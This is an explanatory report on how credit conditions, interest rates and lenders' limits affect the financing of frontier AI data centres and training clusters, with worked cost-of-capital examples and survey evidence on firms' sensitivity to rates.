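# How credit conditions and the cost of capital constrain the pace of frontier AI scaling

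## The money behind frontier AI and what it costs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models available, and the companies that train them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are called frontier labs. Their models run on computing power ("compute"), which takes up a great deal of physical space at this scale. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) points out in *Financing the AI Buildout* that AI needs buildings, power lines, cooling, networks and specialised chips, even though people talk about it as an intangible revolution. A single state-of-the-art data-centre campus costs more than $8 billion, according to Columbia Business School, where Van Nieuwerburgh teaches. Whoever provides that money must do so well before customers pay it back, and wants a return.

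### What a frontier lab buys

Most of a lab's compute goes to training, experiments or inference. Training is the long computation that sets a model's parameters, its internal numbers, by running the model over huge quantities of text, images and practice problems. Experiments are smaller runs that test a new design or data mix before researchers commit to a full training run. Inference is running the released model to answer users. Only inference brings in revenue directly, so a lab has to pay for training and experiments beforehand, from earlier sales or outside funding.

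Each generation of models has needed more compute than the last because of how performance responds to scale. Researchers found around 2020 that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute rises, roughly as L = a·C^(−b), where L is the error, C is the compute, and a and b are constants that come from fitting the curve to experiments. The exponent b is small. If it is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 percent, and the next 11 percent takes another factor of ten. So steady progress along this curve means multiplying compute, not adding to it. (Better algorithms shift the curve, and a lab can also improve answers by spending more at inference, so compute for training isn't the only route.)

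Chips are getting cheaper, but not fast enough to offset the growth in labs' demand for compute. If a lab wants four times as much compute every year, and price-performance (the computation a dollar of hardware buys) improves by 40 percent a year, its bill grows by a factor of 4/1.4, or nearly threefold, each year. According to *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a study by the research group Epoch AI, the largest labs now plan deployments that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits.

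### What the money costs

The cost of capital is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require for funding a company or project. Suppose a company builds a $10 billion data centre with $6 billion of debt at 6 percent and $4 billion from shareholders who expect 11 percent. The lenders require $360 million a year and the shareholders $440 million, for a total of $800 million, or 8 percent, ignoring tax. A company that uses its own cash still bears the cost of shareholders' capital, because they could have taken the cash and invested it elsewhere. Companies can easily overlook this cost because nobody bills them for it.

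A company's hurdle rate is the minimum expected return at which it approves an investment. If the company above sets its hurdle at 12 percent, it turns down a data centre that it expects to return 10 percent, even though its capital costs only 8 percent. Companies set the hurdle above their cost of capital because forecasts tend to be optimistic.

Lenders charge riskier borrowers more. The credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays over government debt of the same length. If the US Treasury pays 5 percent and a company pays 6.5, the spread is 1.5 percentage points. Spreads vary even among giants. Oracle and Meta both sold notes due in 2046 within the same eight days of autumn 2026, Oracle at 8.65 percent and Meta at 7.35 (Moltzen, 2026, *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge*). The Treasury rate underlying both was about the same, so nearly all of the 1.3-point gap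 reflects the market's view that Oracle is riskier.

Microsoft borrowed $4 billion in 2017 at 3.3 percent and must repay it when the debt matures in February 2027. If it replaced that debt at the 6.15 percent it paid on notes this autumn, the yearly interest would rise from $132 million to $246 million. Until the old debt matures, a rise in rates doesn't change what Microsoft pays on that $4 billion.

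Free cash flow is the cash from operations left after capital spending (money spent on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment). In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon generated $42.4 billion from operations and spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, so by Moltzen's calculation its free cash flow was about -$35 billion. A company with negative free cash flow can still be profitable, because accountants spread the cost of a server over the years it is used. But it has to cover the shortfall now, from savings or outside funding.

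### Where the money comes from

For most of the boom, the hyperscalers paid. These are the largest cloud and internet companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta, whose older businesses in advertising, software and retail generate a great deal of cash. Fortune (2025) reported Goldman Sachs's observation that cash already on tech companies' balance sheets had covered most capital spending over the previous three years. According to the summary by 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, the US Federal Reserve's November 2026 review of financial stability said that strong cash flow had limited the hyperscalers' need to borrow, at least until this year. By January 2026, economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, were already describing a move "from cash flows to debt" in the subtitle of *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and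 Rees, 2026).

Bonds and loans now fill much of the gap. Hyperscalers mostly sell investment-grade bonds, which credit-rating agencies judge unlikely to default. By mid-2026 the four biggest had sold over $170 billion of debt that year, more than four times their annual average before AI, according to Goldman Sachs (2026). Oracle is large enough to belong in this group, but its finances are much weaker. According to the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*AI债务发行爆棚 科技巨头2026年已达4890亿美元*, 2026), Oracle's long-term debt rose in a year from $96 billion to $149 billion, against $31.3 billion of cash, and S&P cut its credit rating to BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating.

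Neoclouds, specialised companies that rent out AI chips, depend on debt far more because they have no search or retail business to pay for the chips. They borrow against their customers' contracts and the chips themselves. CoreWeave, one of the largest, raised $7.5 billion in one such deal from funds including Blackstone's. Schmedders (2026) notes in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* that Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue, and that one of CoreWeave's loans runs about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. For those last two years, the lenders are relying on contracts that customers haven't signed yet.

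Leases let a strong company use a data centre that somebody else borrowed to build. The best-known case is Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. Meta owns 20 percent of the venture, and funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80 percent. A special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this deal, raised about $27 billion of debt. Meta will rent the finished building, and its rent will repay the investors. The lease can run to 2049, but according to Schmedders, Meta may end it every four years. If it does, the site goes up for sale and Meta covers any shortfall below an agreed minimum. The debt stays off Meta's balance sheet. Critics argued in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026) that this makes Meta look healthier and less indebted than it is, and so lets it borrow more.

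Equity means selling a share of the company. It suits companies whose future is hard to judge, because shareholders have no fixed claim to repayment. AI's early funding came largely from a small circle of venture investors, but *The AI Boom Is Becoming a Credit Bet* (Bazilian, 2026) describes a shift to a system that spans many kinds of asset. Publicly traded companies can raise equity too. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Meta is creating a new class of shares that would let it sell stock without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, although it had announced no plan to raise money.

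Labs, and the neoclouds and developers that serve them, also lean on their suppliers. The clearest example is Anthropic's purchase of the use of more than a gigawatt of TPUs, Google's AI chips, which Epoch AI traced in detail:

1. Anthropic signs a five-year lease on the chips.
2. A special purpose vehicle borrows $34.5 billion from investors in stages, buys the racks as they arrive and owns them.
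3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom, which profits from every rack, can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. It then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

Most of the debt backed by Broadcom pays 5.75 percent interest, while the remaining $4.5 billion, which Broadcom does not back, pays 8.5 percent. The 2.75-point difference overstates the value of Broadcom's backing, because the cheaper debt is also repaid first. Still, it gives an idea of what a lab without a long record of steady cash flow has to pay to borrow on its own credit, and why it looks for a supplier with better credit. Data centre financing follows the same pattern. Project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion for five data centres that the neocloud Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use, and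 Google backs part of the rent.

Chip designers often guarantee the resale value of the processors that smaller companies buy on credit, and sometimes buy shares in those companies as well. Money then flows from supplier to customer and back as chip orders. According to 樊's summary, the Federal Reserve calls this circular financing and warns that a downturn could cost the guarantors much more than their balance sheets show.

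### The scale in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $405 billion on capital investment in 2025. Goldman Sachs expected them to spend $750 billion in 2026 and close to $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to 中财网's *高盛预测2027年科技巨头AI投资35%靠债务* (2026). The companies' own guidance for 2026, excluding Oracle, totals $720–740 billion, according to the blog *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts that at nearly three times the 2024 level.

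The cash flow figures below come from 王 (2026), *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, and the guidance comes from Fitzgerald. Amazon's figure doesn't quite match the subtraction above because definitions of free cash flow differ slightly.

| Company | Capital spending expected for 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
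| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

Oracle is the fourth company with a shortfall, of $5.4 billion by Moltzen's figures. A single quarter can overstate or understate the strain on cash. Alphabet's shortfall includes a $5.2 billion European fine and a build-up of chips for sale, while Microsoft had a surplus partly because suppliers delivered capacity late and it spent less than planned. Together, the four companies in the table ran about $26 billion short in a quarter when they spent over $210 billion, so their own businesses still paid for most of the spending. But their combined twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, by Fitzgerald's count, and S&P expects free cash flow for the largest spenders as a group to stay negative through 2027 and not recover until 2029.

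Debt is usually said to fund about a third of the spending, an estimate that traces back to Goldman Sachs. The bank put bond sales by the five companies at 26 percent of their capital spending in 2025, about 33 percent in 2026 and 35 percent in 2027. 中财网 notes that this leaves out leases, debt in partners' vehicles and borrowing by everyone else in the industry, so the share for the whole buildout is at least a third. The big cloud companies had directly issued only about 40 percent of the $489 billion of AI-related debt that Goldman counted by July.

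The Federal Reserve's totals are broader. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, reported that new issues of debt tied to advanced computing reached more than $680 billion by October, against $130 billion in all of 2023, and made up about 31 percent of this year's investment-grade borrowing by nonfinancial companies. More than $1.1 trillion of public debt is outstanding. Seven large technology companies also have over $3 trillion of commitments that don't count as debt. Over $1 trillion of that is leases that haven't started, and the rest is guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays for capacity whether or not it uses it. The $3 trillion is a maximum and is undiscounted, so a dollar due in 2040 counts the same as a dollar due next month. Adding it to the debt would therefore exaggerate what the companies owe, but the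 commitments do mean that much of the spending for the next few years is already under contract.

Forecasters expect external finance to matter more. Morgan Stanley projected nearly $3 trillion of AI infrastructure investment worldwide through 2028, half of it externally financed, according to Fortune (2026). That total already looks low, given that Goldman Sachs's figures for just five companies add up to over $2.3 trillion for 2025 to 2027. Goldman's asset management arm expects $1.8 trillion of AI investment and over $600 billion of new debt in 2027 alone, according to Free Press Journal's *Investors Urged To Remain Selective In 2027* (2026).

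### Cheap money or strong demand

One view is that AI progress depends on cheap, plentiful money. Mills (2026) argues in *The debt-fueled AI boom is cracking* that companies will spend a projected $7 trillion on AI infrastructure through 2030, while the research firm Gartner expects no more than $3.6 trillion of related revenue over the same years, so lenders have to cover the difference, trusting that they will be repaid. Phillips likewise thinks the boom depends on investors' and lenders' willingness to keep funding it. If that is right, more expensive credit means fewer clusters and slower model development, and the lenders' retreat in autumn 2026 was an early warning.

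The opposing view is that customers and cash flow set the pace, and interest rates have only a marginal effect. Epoch AI argues that financing is unlikely to be the binding limit in the near term. Anthropic had less than $9 billion of annualised revenue when it announced its buildout, yet investors supplied nearly $50 billion of debt. By May 2026 that revenue had passed $47 billion. Demand for cloud computing looks just as strong. By 王's figures, third-quarter revenue grew 39 percent at Amazon's cloud business, 48 percent at Microsoft's Azure and 103 percent at Google Cloud. A company that expects returns to match that growth won't cancel a data centre because its borrowing rate rises by one percentage point.

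Epoch AI's example is a good one, but it is only one, and lenders assembled much of the financing in early 2026, when credit was easy. It also depends on backing from Broadcom and Google, which they may offer less readily in a bad year. The debt share is weaker evidence for the other side than it looks, because a company may borrow a third of its budget out of need or because it would rather keep its savings. Meta still had over $82 billion in cash and securities when its free cash flow turned negative, while CoreWeave has to borrow. Much of the disagreement depends on whether companies like Meta or companies like CoreWeave supply the next unit of frontier compute, and whether companies like Meta would step in if the others had to stop.

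## What a higher interest rate adds to the cost of a training cluster

A company pays for most of a training cluster before it starts running, then uses it for years. Converting the purchase price into an equal yearly charge helps show how much a higher interest rate adds to the cost.

### From a price to a yearly charge

Suppose a company pays P for an asset that lasts n years and is worthless afterwards, and its cost of capital is r. The yearly charge A is the amount the asset must bring in at the end of each year to repay the price and give investors their return. A dollar that arrives in a year is worth only 1/(1+r) dollars today, so

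P = A/(1+r) + A/(1+r)² + … + A/(1+r)^n

Multiplying both sides by (1+r) moves every payment one year earlier. Subtracting the original line then cancels everything on the right except the first and last terms, which leaves r·P = A·(1 − (1+r)^−n), and therefore

A = P·r / (1 − (1+r)^−n)

At a 10 percent annual cost of capital, a $1,000 machine that lasts two years has to bring in $576 a year. After one year the company owes its investors $1,100, pays them $576 and still owes $524. By the end of the second year that balance has grown to $576, and the second payment clears it.

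Economists call the yearly cost of using an asset its user cost of capital. In its simplest form, which leaves out taxes, it is P·(r + d), where d is the share of its value that the asset loses in a year. The formula for A covers the same two costs, investors' return and the loss of value, but spreads them evenly over the asset's life. The user cost is a better measure of the cost in any single year, especially for chips, which lose value fast when better ones come out. If a chip loses 30 percent of its value in its first year and r is 7 percent, the user cost that year is 37 percent of the price, and raising r to 8 percent raises it to 38 percent.

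### A $15 billion cluster

Take an illustrative cluster with $10 billion of chips that last 5 years and $5 billion of buildings and power equipment that last 20. The formula gives these yearly charges:

| | At 7% | At 8% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $2.44 billion | $2.50 billion | $2.98 billion |
| Buildings and power | $0.47 billion | $0.51 billion | $0.80 billion |
| Whole cluster | $2.91 billion | $3.01 billion | $3.78 billion |

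Raising the interest rate from 7 to 8 percent adds about $103 million, or 3.5 percent, to the cluster's yearly cost. A company with a fixed yearly budget would have to make its cluster 3.4 percent smaller, which is minor compared with demand that may quadruple in a year. Raising the rate from 7 to 15 percent adds $870 million a year, or 30 percent, and the company would have to make its cluster 23 percent smaller.

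Both 7 and 15 percent are realistic rates for a neocloud. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 96 percent of CoreWeave's debt carries 7 percent interest, because most of its signed customers have top credit ratings. Buyers of its plain bonds, which fund the next data centres, want 15 to 16 percent. Lenders also charge different rates to companies in the same business. Insider Monkey's *CoreWeave Pays SOFR +5.5%. Nebius Pays +2.5%* compares two neoclouds' loans by their margin over SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight borrowing. An increase equal to that three-point gap, from 7 to 10 percent, would add 11 percent to the yearly charge for this cluster if it were funded entirely by debt.

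A higher interest rate raises the cost of chips by a smaller percentage than the cost of buildings because investors in chips get their money back sooner. At 7 percent, the company has to recover $12.2 billion over five years on its $10 billion of chips, and investors' return makes up 18 percent of that amount. On its $5 billion of buildings and power, it has to recover $9.4 billion over 20 years, and the return makes up 47 percent. Raising the rate by one percentage point therefore increases the amount to recover by 2.7 percent for chips and 7.9 percent for buildings and power.

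How long the chips last is itself uncertain, and it matters more than a point of interest does:

| Chip life | Yearly charge for the cluster at 7% | Increase at 8% | Increase at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $4.28 billion | 2.5% | 21% |
| 5 years | $2.91 billion | 3.5% | 30% |
| 7 years | $2.33 billion | 4.4% | 38% |

A cluster with short-lived chips is less sensitive to interest rates, but only because its annual charge is already so high. If the chips last four years instead of five, the annual charge at 7 percent interest rises by 18 percent, about as much as if the rate had risen to 12 percent. A company that can't predict when its chips will become obsolete has more reason to worry about that than about interest rates.

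The r in the formula is the company's overall cost of capital, including debt and equity, which usually moves less than the rate on loans. If debt supplies 60 percent of a company's funding, a one-point rise in the loan rate raises its cost of capital by only 0.6 points, provided shareholders require the same return as before. Electricity, staff and repairs cost the same at any interest rate, so the percentage rise in total cost is smaller still. Construction time increases the effect. If a company pays for a building two years before it opens, financing adds 14.5 percent to the building's cost by opening day when the cost of capital is 7 percent, and 16.6 percent when it is 8 percent.

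### When most of the money is borrowed

A company with a wide profit margin can easily absorb a 3.5 percent rise in cost, but many of the developers that build data centres and rent them out don't have that margin. 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, which draws on The Information's *Meta Data Center Deal Tests Limits of AI Debt Markets*, gives the example of a project that has to return 12 percent when borrowing costs nearly that much. It also reports that some projects are now close to breaking even.

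Suppose such a project costs $1 billion and returns 12 percent a year, or $120 million, and the owner borrows 80 percent of the price. If the interest rate is 8 percent, the owner pays $64 million in interest and keeps $56 million, a 28 percent return on the $200 million it put in. At 10 percent, the owner's return falls to 20 percent. At 12 percent, the owner pays $96 million in interest and makes 12 percent, the same as the lenders. Because the owner is the first to lose money if anything goes wrong, it has little reason to build on those terms.

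In general, if the project returns R, the loan costs i and the borrowed share is b, the owner's return is (R − b·i)/(1 − b). Each extra point of interest lowers that return by b/(1 − b) points, which is four points for this developer and half a point for a company that borrows a third of the price. Borrowing also magnifies any shortfall in the project's return. If the project returns 10 percent instead of 12 and the loan costs 12, the owner keeps $4 million on its $200 million. Lenders who see that possibility may refuse the loan before the owner gives up on the project.

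Most deals are not yet so tight. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner that is building a data centre for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 7.875 percent interest and 98.5 cents on the dollar. It therefore pays about 8 percent a year on the cash it received, and must repay the bonds at full face value. That's a lot for a project with Meta as its tenant, but well short of 12 percent. Connor Minnaar, a bond portfolio manager whom 董 quotes, thinks many companies are racing to bring capacity online and treat the cost of finance as secondary. If tenants are in that much of a hurry, a developer can pass higher interest on to them through the rent, unless it signed a fixed-rent lease before locking in its loan.

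### How much firms respond to interest rates

The formula gives the change in cost, but not how much less companies would then invest. Economists have found this effect hard to measure, because rates tend to be high when companies are keen to invest. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026) reports that surging data-centre investment itself pushes rates up, so rates and AI spending could rise together even if higher rates hold spending back.

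Some studies estimate the elasticity of investment to the whole user cost, including taxes, which is the percentage fall in investment for each 1 percent rise in that cost. Bitros and Nadiri (2017) report that most estimates lie between 0.4 and 0.7, though some are near 0 and others above 1. For the $15 billion cluster, an elasticity of 0.4 to 0.7 implies that a rate increase from 7 to 8 percent would cut investment by 1.4 to 2.4 percent, and an increase from 7 to 15 percent would cut it by 10 to 17 percent. These figures may overstate the effect of interest rates. *The Insensitivity of Investment to Interest Rates* (Sharpe and Suarez, 2014) reports that the few studies that separated the parts of user cost generally found that taxes and equipment prices affected investment, but higher interest rates did not reduce it.

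Sharpe and Suarez tried asking companies directly. In September 2012, a survey of finance chiefs at about 550 US nonfinancial firms asked how far their borrowing costs would have to rise, with demand and other costs unchanged, before they delayed or stopped investment projects. Of the 534 who answered:

- 16 percent would react to a rise of one point or less
- another 16 percent would react to a rise of two points
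- 31 percent would react only to three points or more
- 37 percent would probably not change their plans at all.

Firms were even less responsive to falling rates, and 68 percent said they would not invest more however far their borrowing costs fell. About half of the firms that would ignore a rise said they didn't depend on new debt, mostly because they had enough cash. Firms that planned to borrow were 28 percentage points more likely to cut back than similar firms that didn't. Among firms that didn't expect a sharp fall in revenue, an extra 10 percent of expected growth made a firm 11 percentage points less likely to react.

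Hurdle rates, the minimum returns that companies require on new projects, help explain this. In an earlier 2012 survey, the average firm's hurdle rate was 14.1 percent, when a typical company at the lower end of investment grade could borrow at about 4 percent. The median was 12 percent among the slowest-growing fifth of firms and 18.5 percent among the fastest-growing fifth. If a company only approves projects that return at least 18.5 percent, most of them are still worth doing when its borrowing rate rises by a percentage point. The most common hurdle rate had stayed at 15 percent since the mid-1980s while interest rates fell by 8 percentage points, so Sharpe and Suarez suspect that companies use a rule of thumb.

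Finance chiefs' survey answers may differ from what their companies do. Long-term rates did rise by about one percentage point over the following year, and when surveyed again, the finance chiefs reported reactions as limited as they had predicted. But the questions covered only whether firms would cut back, not by how much.

*Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) tracks the cost of capital and the hurdle rate, or required return on new investment, that about 2,500 large firms in 20 countries reported from 2002 to 2021. The data come from 74,000 paragraphs of calls between managers and investors. Over periods shorter than two years, changes in a firm's cost of capital had no detectable link to its hurdle rate. Over three to four years, a one-point rise in the cost of capital went with a 0.25-point rise in the hurdle rate. The two moved nearly one for one only over more than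 ten years, or more than five according to the same economists' later summary, *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (2025). If the company buying the $15 billion cluster raises its required return by a quarter of a point instead of a full point, the yearly charge in its calculations rises by 0.9 percent instead of 3.5 percent.

Most firms revise their estimate of their cost of capital every year but deliberately leave their hurdle rate alone. Many managers argue that a stable hurdle rate keeps investment decisions prudent and stops executives from building empires. Gormsen and Huber calculate that the gap between the hurdle rate and the cost of capital makes investment about a tenth as sensitive to the cost of capital as a textbook model implies. *Sticky Discount Rates*, by Fukui, Gormsen and Huber, found that about 15 percent of firms change their hurdle rate within a year and a half and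 40 percent within five years. It also found that the share hardly moved when funding costs jumped in the early 2020s, so even large shocks don't seem to make firms adjust faster.

Best, Born and Menkhoff (2026), in *The Impact of Interest*, found a larger response. In December 2023 they asked 3,295 German firms how their investment plans would change if loan rates were lower than expected for two years. The reduction, chosen at random for each firm, was 0.5, 1, 3 or 4 percentage points. Firms that already planned to invest said they would invest an average of 7 percent more for each point. Only about 35 percent of these firms reacted to a one-point cut, but those that did raised their planned investment by roughly a fifth.

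Best and colleagues suggest that the American survey found a weaker response because interest rates were close to zero in 2012. Rates in late 2026 are much closer to those in the German study. Many of the German firms also changed their investment plans without changing their hurdle rates, which weakens the case that slow-moving hurdle rates protect investment. However, the median firm in the study had 38 employees, and the question covered only rate cuts. Firms that responded strongly in the survey had also adjusted more when rates rose in 2022–23, which suggests that increases have a similar effect.

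The German study also partly supports the point about short-lived assets. Investment rose by about 5 percent in information and communication, where computers and software wear out quickly, and by more than 15 percent in real estate and hospitality, which own long-lived buildings. But the rate at which assets wear out explained only about 15 percent of the differences between industries. *Structural Changes in Investment and the Waning Power of Monetary Policy* (Bloesch and Weber, 2026) found that US spending on software and research responds about a tenth as much to interest-rate shocks as other investment does, while equipment does respond. Lifespan may be only part of the reason, since firms can rarely pledge software to a lender and so pay for it from savings. Neoclouds, however, borrow against their AI chips, which are short-lived like software but can serve as collateral like a building.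 None of these studies isolates an asset of that kind.

### Where AI companies may differ

Many people close to the AI buildout expect rates to matter little. Fortune (2025) reported that Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, did not think data-centre spending was "especially interest-sensitive", because companies base it on long-run expectations. Slok (2026), in *Fed Fighting FOMO*, noted in May that forecasts of 2027 capital spending kept rising even as rates went up. Slok is chief economist at Apollo, which finances data centres, and the forecasts might have risen faster if rates had been lower. But the view that rates matter little fits the survey evidence on growth, since the big cloud businesses are growing far faster than almost any firm in those surveys.

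Finance chiefs who would ignore a rate rise mostly said they already had enough cash. Hyperscalers were in the same position until this year, but free cash flow is now negative at most of them, so they look more like the firms that planned to borrow. Neoclouds and project companies raise money deal by deal, so a higher rate immediately raises the cost of financing each new project, whatever hurdle rate the owner would prefer to keep. Gormsen and Huber found their ten-year lag among large listed companies, so it is probably a poor guide to how CoreWeave decides whether to build.

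Frontier labs have another reason to be sensitive to the interest rate. The yearly charge assumes that a cluster earns money evenly over its life, but a lab may train models at a loss now in the hope of large profits much later. At 8 percent, a dollar of profit ten years away is worth 46 cents today. At 9 percent, it is worth 42 cents, a fall of 9 percent. For a dollar two years away, the fall is under 2 percent. A lab that justifies a cluster by the profits it hopes to make in the 2030s should therefore care about the rate far more than the 3.5 percent increase in yearly cost suggests, unless it expects those profits to be so large that it would build the cluster even if they were worth a tenth less.

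Both surveys also covered changes in borrowing costs with demand unchanged. In practice, lenders often charge AI companies more because they have begun to doubt future demand, and the companies may start to share those doubts. A rise in rates for that reason could cut investment much more than the surveys imply. The rise could also be much larger than any they tested, since the German study went up to 4 points and the American one to "more than 3", while the gap between CoreWeave's secured debt and its plain bonds is at least 8.

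## When lenders and investors refuse at any price

The formula for a cluster's yearly cost assumes that a company willing to pay the going rate can raise the money. Lenders and investors sometimes refuse, and then the company has to build less, even if its project looks good at that rate.

### Why a lender may turn down a higher rate

A lender gets its money back only if the borrower's plans work out. Stiglitz and Weiss (1981) showed in *Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* that lenders can therefore refuse a borrower who offers to pay a higher interest rate.

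Suppose a developer borrows $100 million and can choose between two plans. The cautious plan returns $120 million for certain. The gamble returns $130 million half the time and nothing the other half, in which case the lender loses everything. At 9 percent interest, the cautious plan leaves the developer $11 million and the gamble leaves it $10.5 million on average, so it chooses the cautious plan. At 11 percent, the figures are $9 million and $9.5 million, so it gambles, and the lender gets back only $55.5 million on average. Charging more doesn't help, because at 30 percent the lender would still average only $65 million. The lender does best to charge just under 10 percent. If more developers apply than it has money for, it turns the rest away, even if they offer to pay 11 percent.

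A higher rate also changes who applies. Borrowers with safe projects and modest returns drop out first, while those with risky projects and high potential returns stay, because they keep the gains if they succeed and leave much of the loss to the lender if they fail.

Credit rationing occurs when lenders refuse to lend more even to borrowers willing to pay a higher interest rate. Stiglitz and Weiss argue that this can happen, not that it always does. In their model, when the supply of funds to rationed borrowers shrinks, lenders refuse more of them and leave the rate unchanged. That makes interest rates a poor gauge of how easily companies can borrow. According to 樊's summary of the Federal Reserve's November review, spreads had changed little on investment-grade bonds and risen slightly on riskier ones. But spreads on existing bonds don't show whether a developer was unable to get a loan.

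The theory probably fits some AI borrowers better than others. A special purpose vehicle that is allowed to build only one agreed data centre has little room to gamble, whereas a neocloud that sells plain bonds can spend the money more freely. Lenders also have trouble judging demand. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes the underlying demand for AI hard to gauge. Still, the buyers of CoreWeave's plain bonds are willing to lend at some price, even if it is high, so this isn't rationing in the strict sense.

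### Limits on one borrower or one industry

A lender may also refuse because it already holds too much of the same risk. Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and $10 billion of capital to absorb losses. If $30 billion of the loans depend on AI and a slump wipes out 40 percent of their value, the bank loses $12 billion and fails. An extra percentage point of interest on those loans would bring in only $300 million a year. So lenders cap what they will lend to one borrower or industry, and a borrower can't get around the cap by paying more.

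Crédit Agricole, a French bank, had reached its limit on lending to data centres by July 2026, according to 中财网. It was trying to sell about $19 million of a loan it had made for a Hong Kong data centre in 2023. The sum is small, but a bank at its limit has to sell old loans before it can make new ones. The asset manager Voya had also begun to limit its holdings tied to big tech companies' long-term AI contracts. Regions Financial, an American bank, treats AI spending like any other concentration of credit, as Ni (2026) reports in *How one bank is managing the risk that AI spending dries up*.

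Lenders can hit these caps without any bad news about AI. Advanced computing's share of investment-grade borrowing rose from under 6 percent in 2023 to about 31 percent now, according to 樊. Few lenders' capital grows nearly that fast. The largest US banks already have close to $1 trillion of AI exposure, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), although that broad count includes lending to utilities and private-credit funds.

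Banks can make room for more lending through synthetic risk transfers, in which they keep a loan but pay outside investors to bear part of any loss. JPMorgan and Citigroup were seeking such investors in November, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan, Citi Seek Investors for AI Loan Credit-Risk Transfers* (2026). This only works while those investors can take on more risk, and some of the risk may return to the banks indirectly. The Chicago Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, notes that a bank may lend to a private-credit firm that funds data centres, and that such indirect exposure is hard to measure with regulators' data.

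### Debt that falls due too early

Refinancing risk is the danger that a loan falls due before the asset has paid for itself and nobody will replace the loan. Suppose a developer borrows $800 million at 8 percent for a building that will last 20 years. It pays $81 million a year, enough to clear the debt over 20 years, but the loan falls due after five, when the developer still owes $697 million. If a new lender charges 12 percent over the remaining 15 years, the yearly payment rises to $102 million, which the developer may still be able to afford. If no lender steps in, the developer has to find the whole $697 million at once.

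An owner that can't refinance may lose the building, but a new owner can keep the chips running. The larger effect on AI is probably on new data centres, since companies that use their cash to repay old loans have less left to build with. Refinancing is less of a problem for chips when the loan is fully repaid within the customer's contract, as with Anthropic's five-year lease of TPUs.

Banks that finance construction face a similar risk. A group led by Morgan Stanley planned to sell $15 billion of below-investment-grade debt on a Texas data centre that Anthropic will rent with Google's backing. According to *Bankernas AI-larm* (Colliander, 2026), the banks meant to refinance the loans in the bond market as soon as the developer had drawn them. If too few investors buy the bonds, the loans stay with the banks and use up lending capacity they wanted for other projects.

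The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* warned in May 2026 that higher interest rates could reduce the supply of credit by lowering the value of the fixed-rate assets that lenders hold. A ten-year bond that pays 5 percent loses about 7 percent of its value when the market rate rises to 6 percent. A lender that takes such losses has less capital to support new loans.

### Raising money from shareholders

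Equity never falls due, so it avoids refinancing risk. Whether it also avoids rationing depends on the model. As Stiglitz (1995) notes in *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing in Markets with Adverse Selection*, later economists showed that rationing disappears from the 1981 model if entrepreneurs sell shares instead of borrowing. In other models, including one by Myers and Majluf, investors can ration equity too. Managers know more about their company than outsiders do, so outsiders may take a share sale as a sign that the shares are overpriced and offer less. A company with good prospects may then decide not to sell.

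A fall in the share price makes this worse. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, which its managers believe are worth $100 each, and it needs $1 billion. At a market price of $100, it sells 10 million new shares. If the price has fallen to $40, it has to sell 25 million. If the managers are right, the company is then worth $11 billion, or $88 for each of its 125 million shares, and the existing shareholders have given up $1.2 billion of value to raise $1 billion. They would do better to skip any project whose expected profit, in today's money, is less than $1.2 billion.

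Investors in young companies usually invest in stages. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, in *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation*, explain that nobody can know the potential of a new technology without testing it through a series of investments. Staging lets investors stop when the results are bad, but it also leaves the company dependent on market sentiment each time it needs money.

The same economists call this dependence financing risk, and Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2017), in *Financing Risk and Innovation*, show how it can stop a good project. One set of values from their charts, read as millions of dollars, works like this:

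- Each round of funding costs $100 million, and investors want a 10 percent return per round.
- After each round, there is a 50 percent chance that another company buys the startup, a 20 percent chance that it fails and a 30 percent chance that it needs another round.
- A buyer pays $300 million while investors are funding such startups, but only $100 million when they have stopped, because the startup then has little bargaining power.
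- Whether the funding market is open or closed, there is an 80 percent chance that it will be the same next round.

If funding were always available, the project would be worth $50 million more than it cost. The formula gives a net value of $23 million when the market is open but might close, and −$35 million when it is closed. Investors are right to refuse in a closed market, even though the technology hasn't changed. This result depends on the lower sale price. If a closed market only deprived the startup of later rounds, a first round that was worthwhile by itself would still attract an investor, and so would the next.

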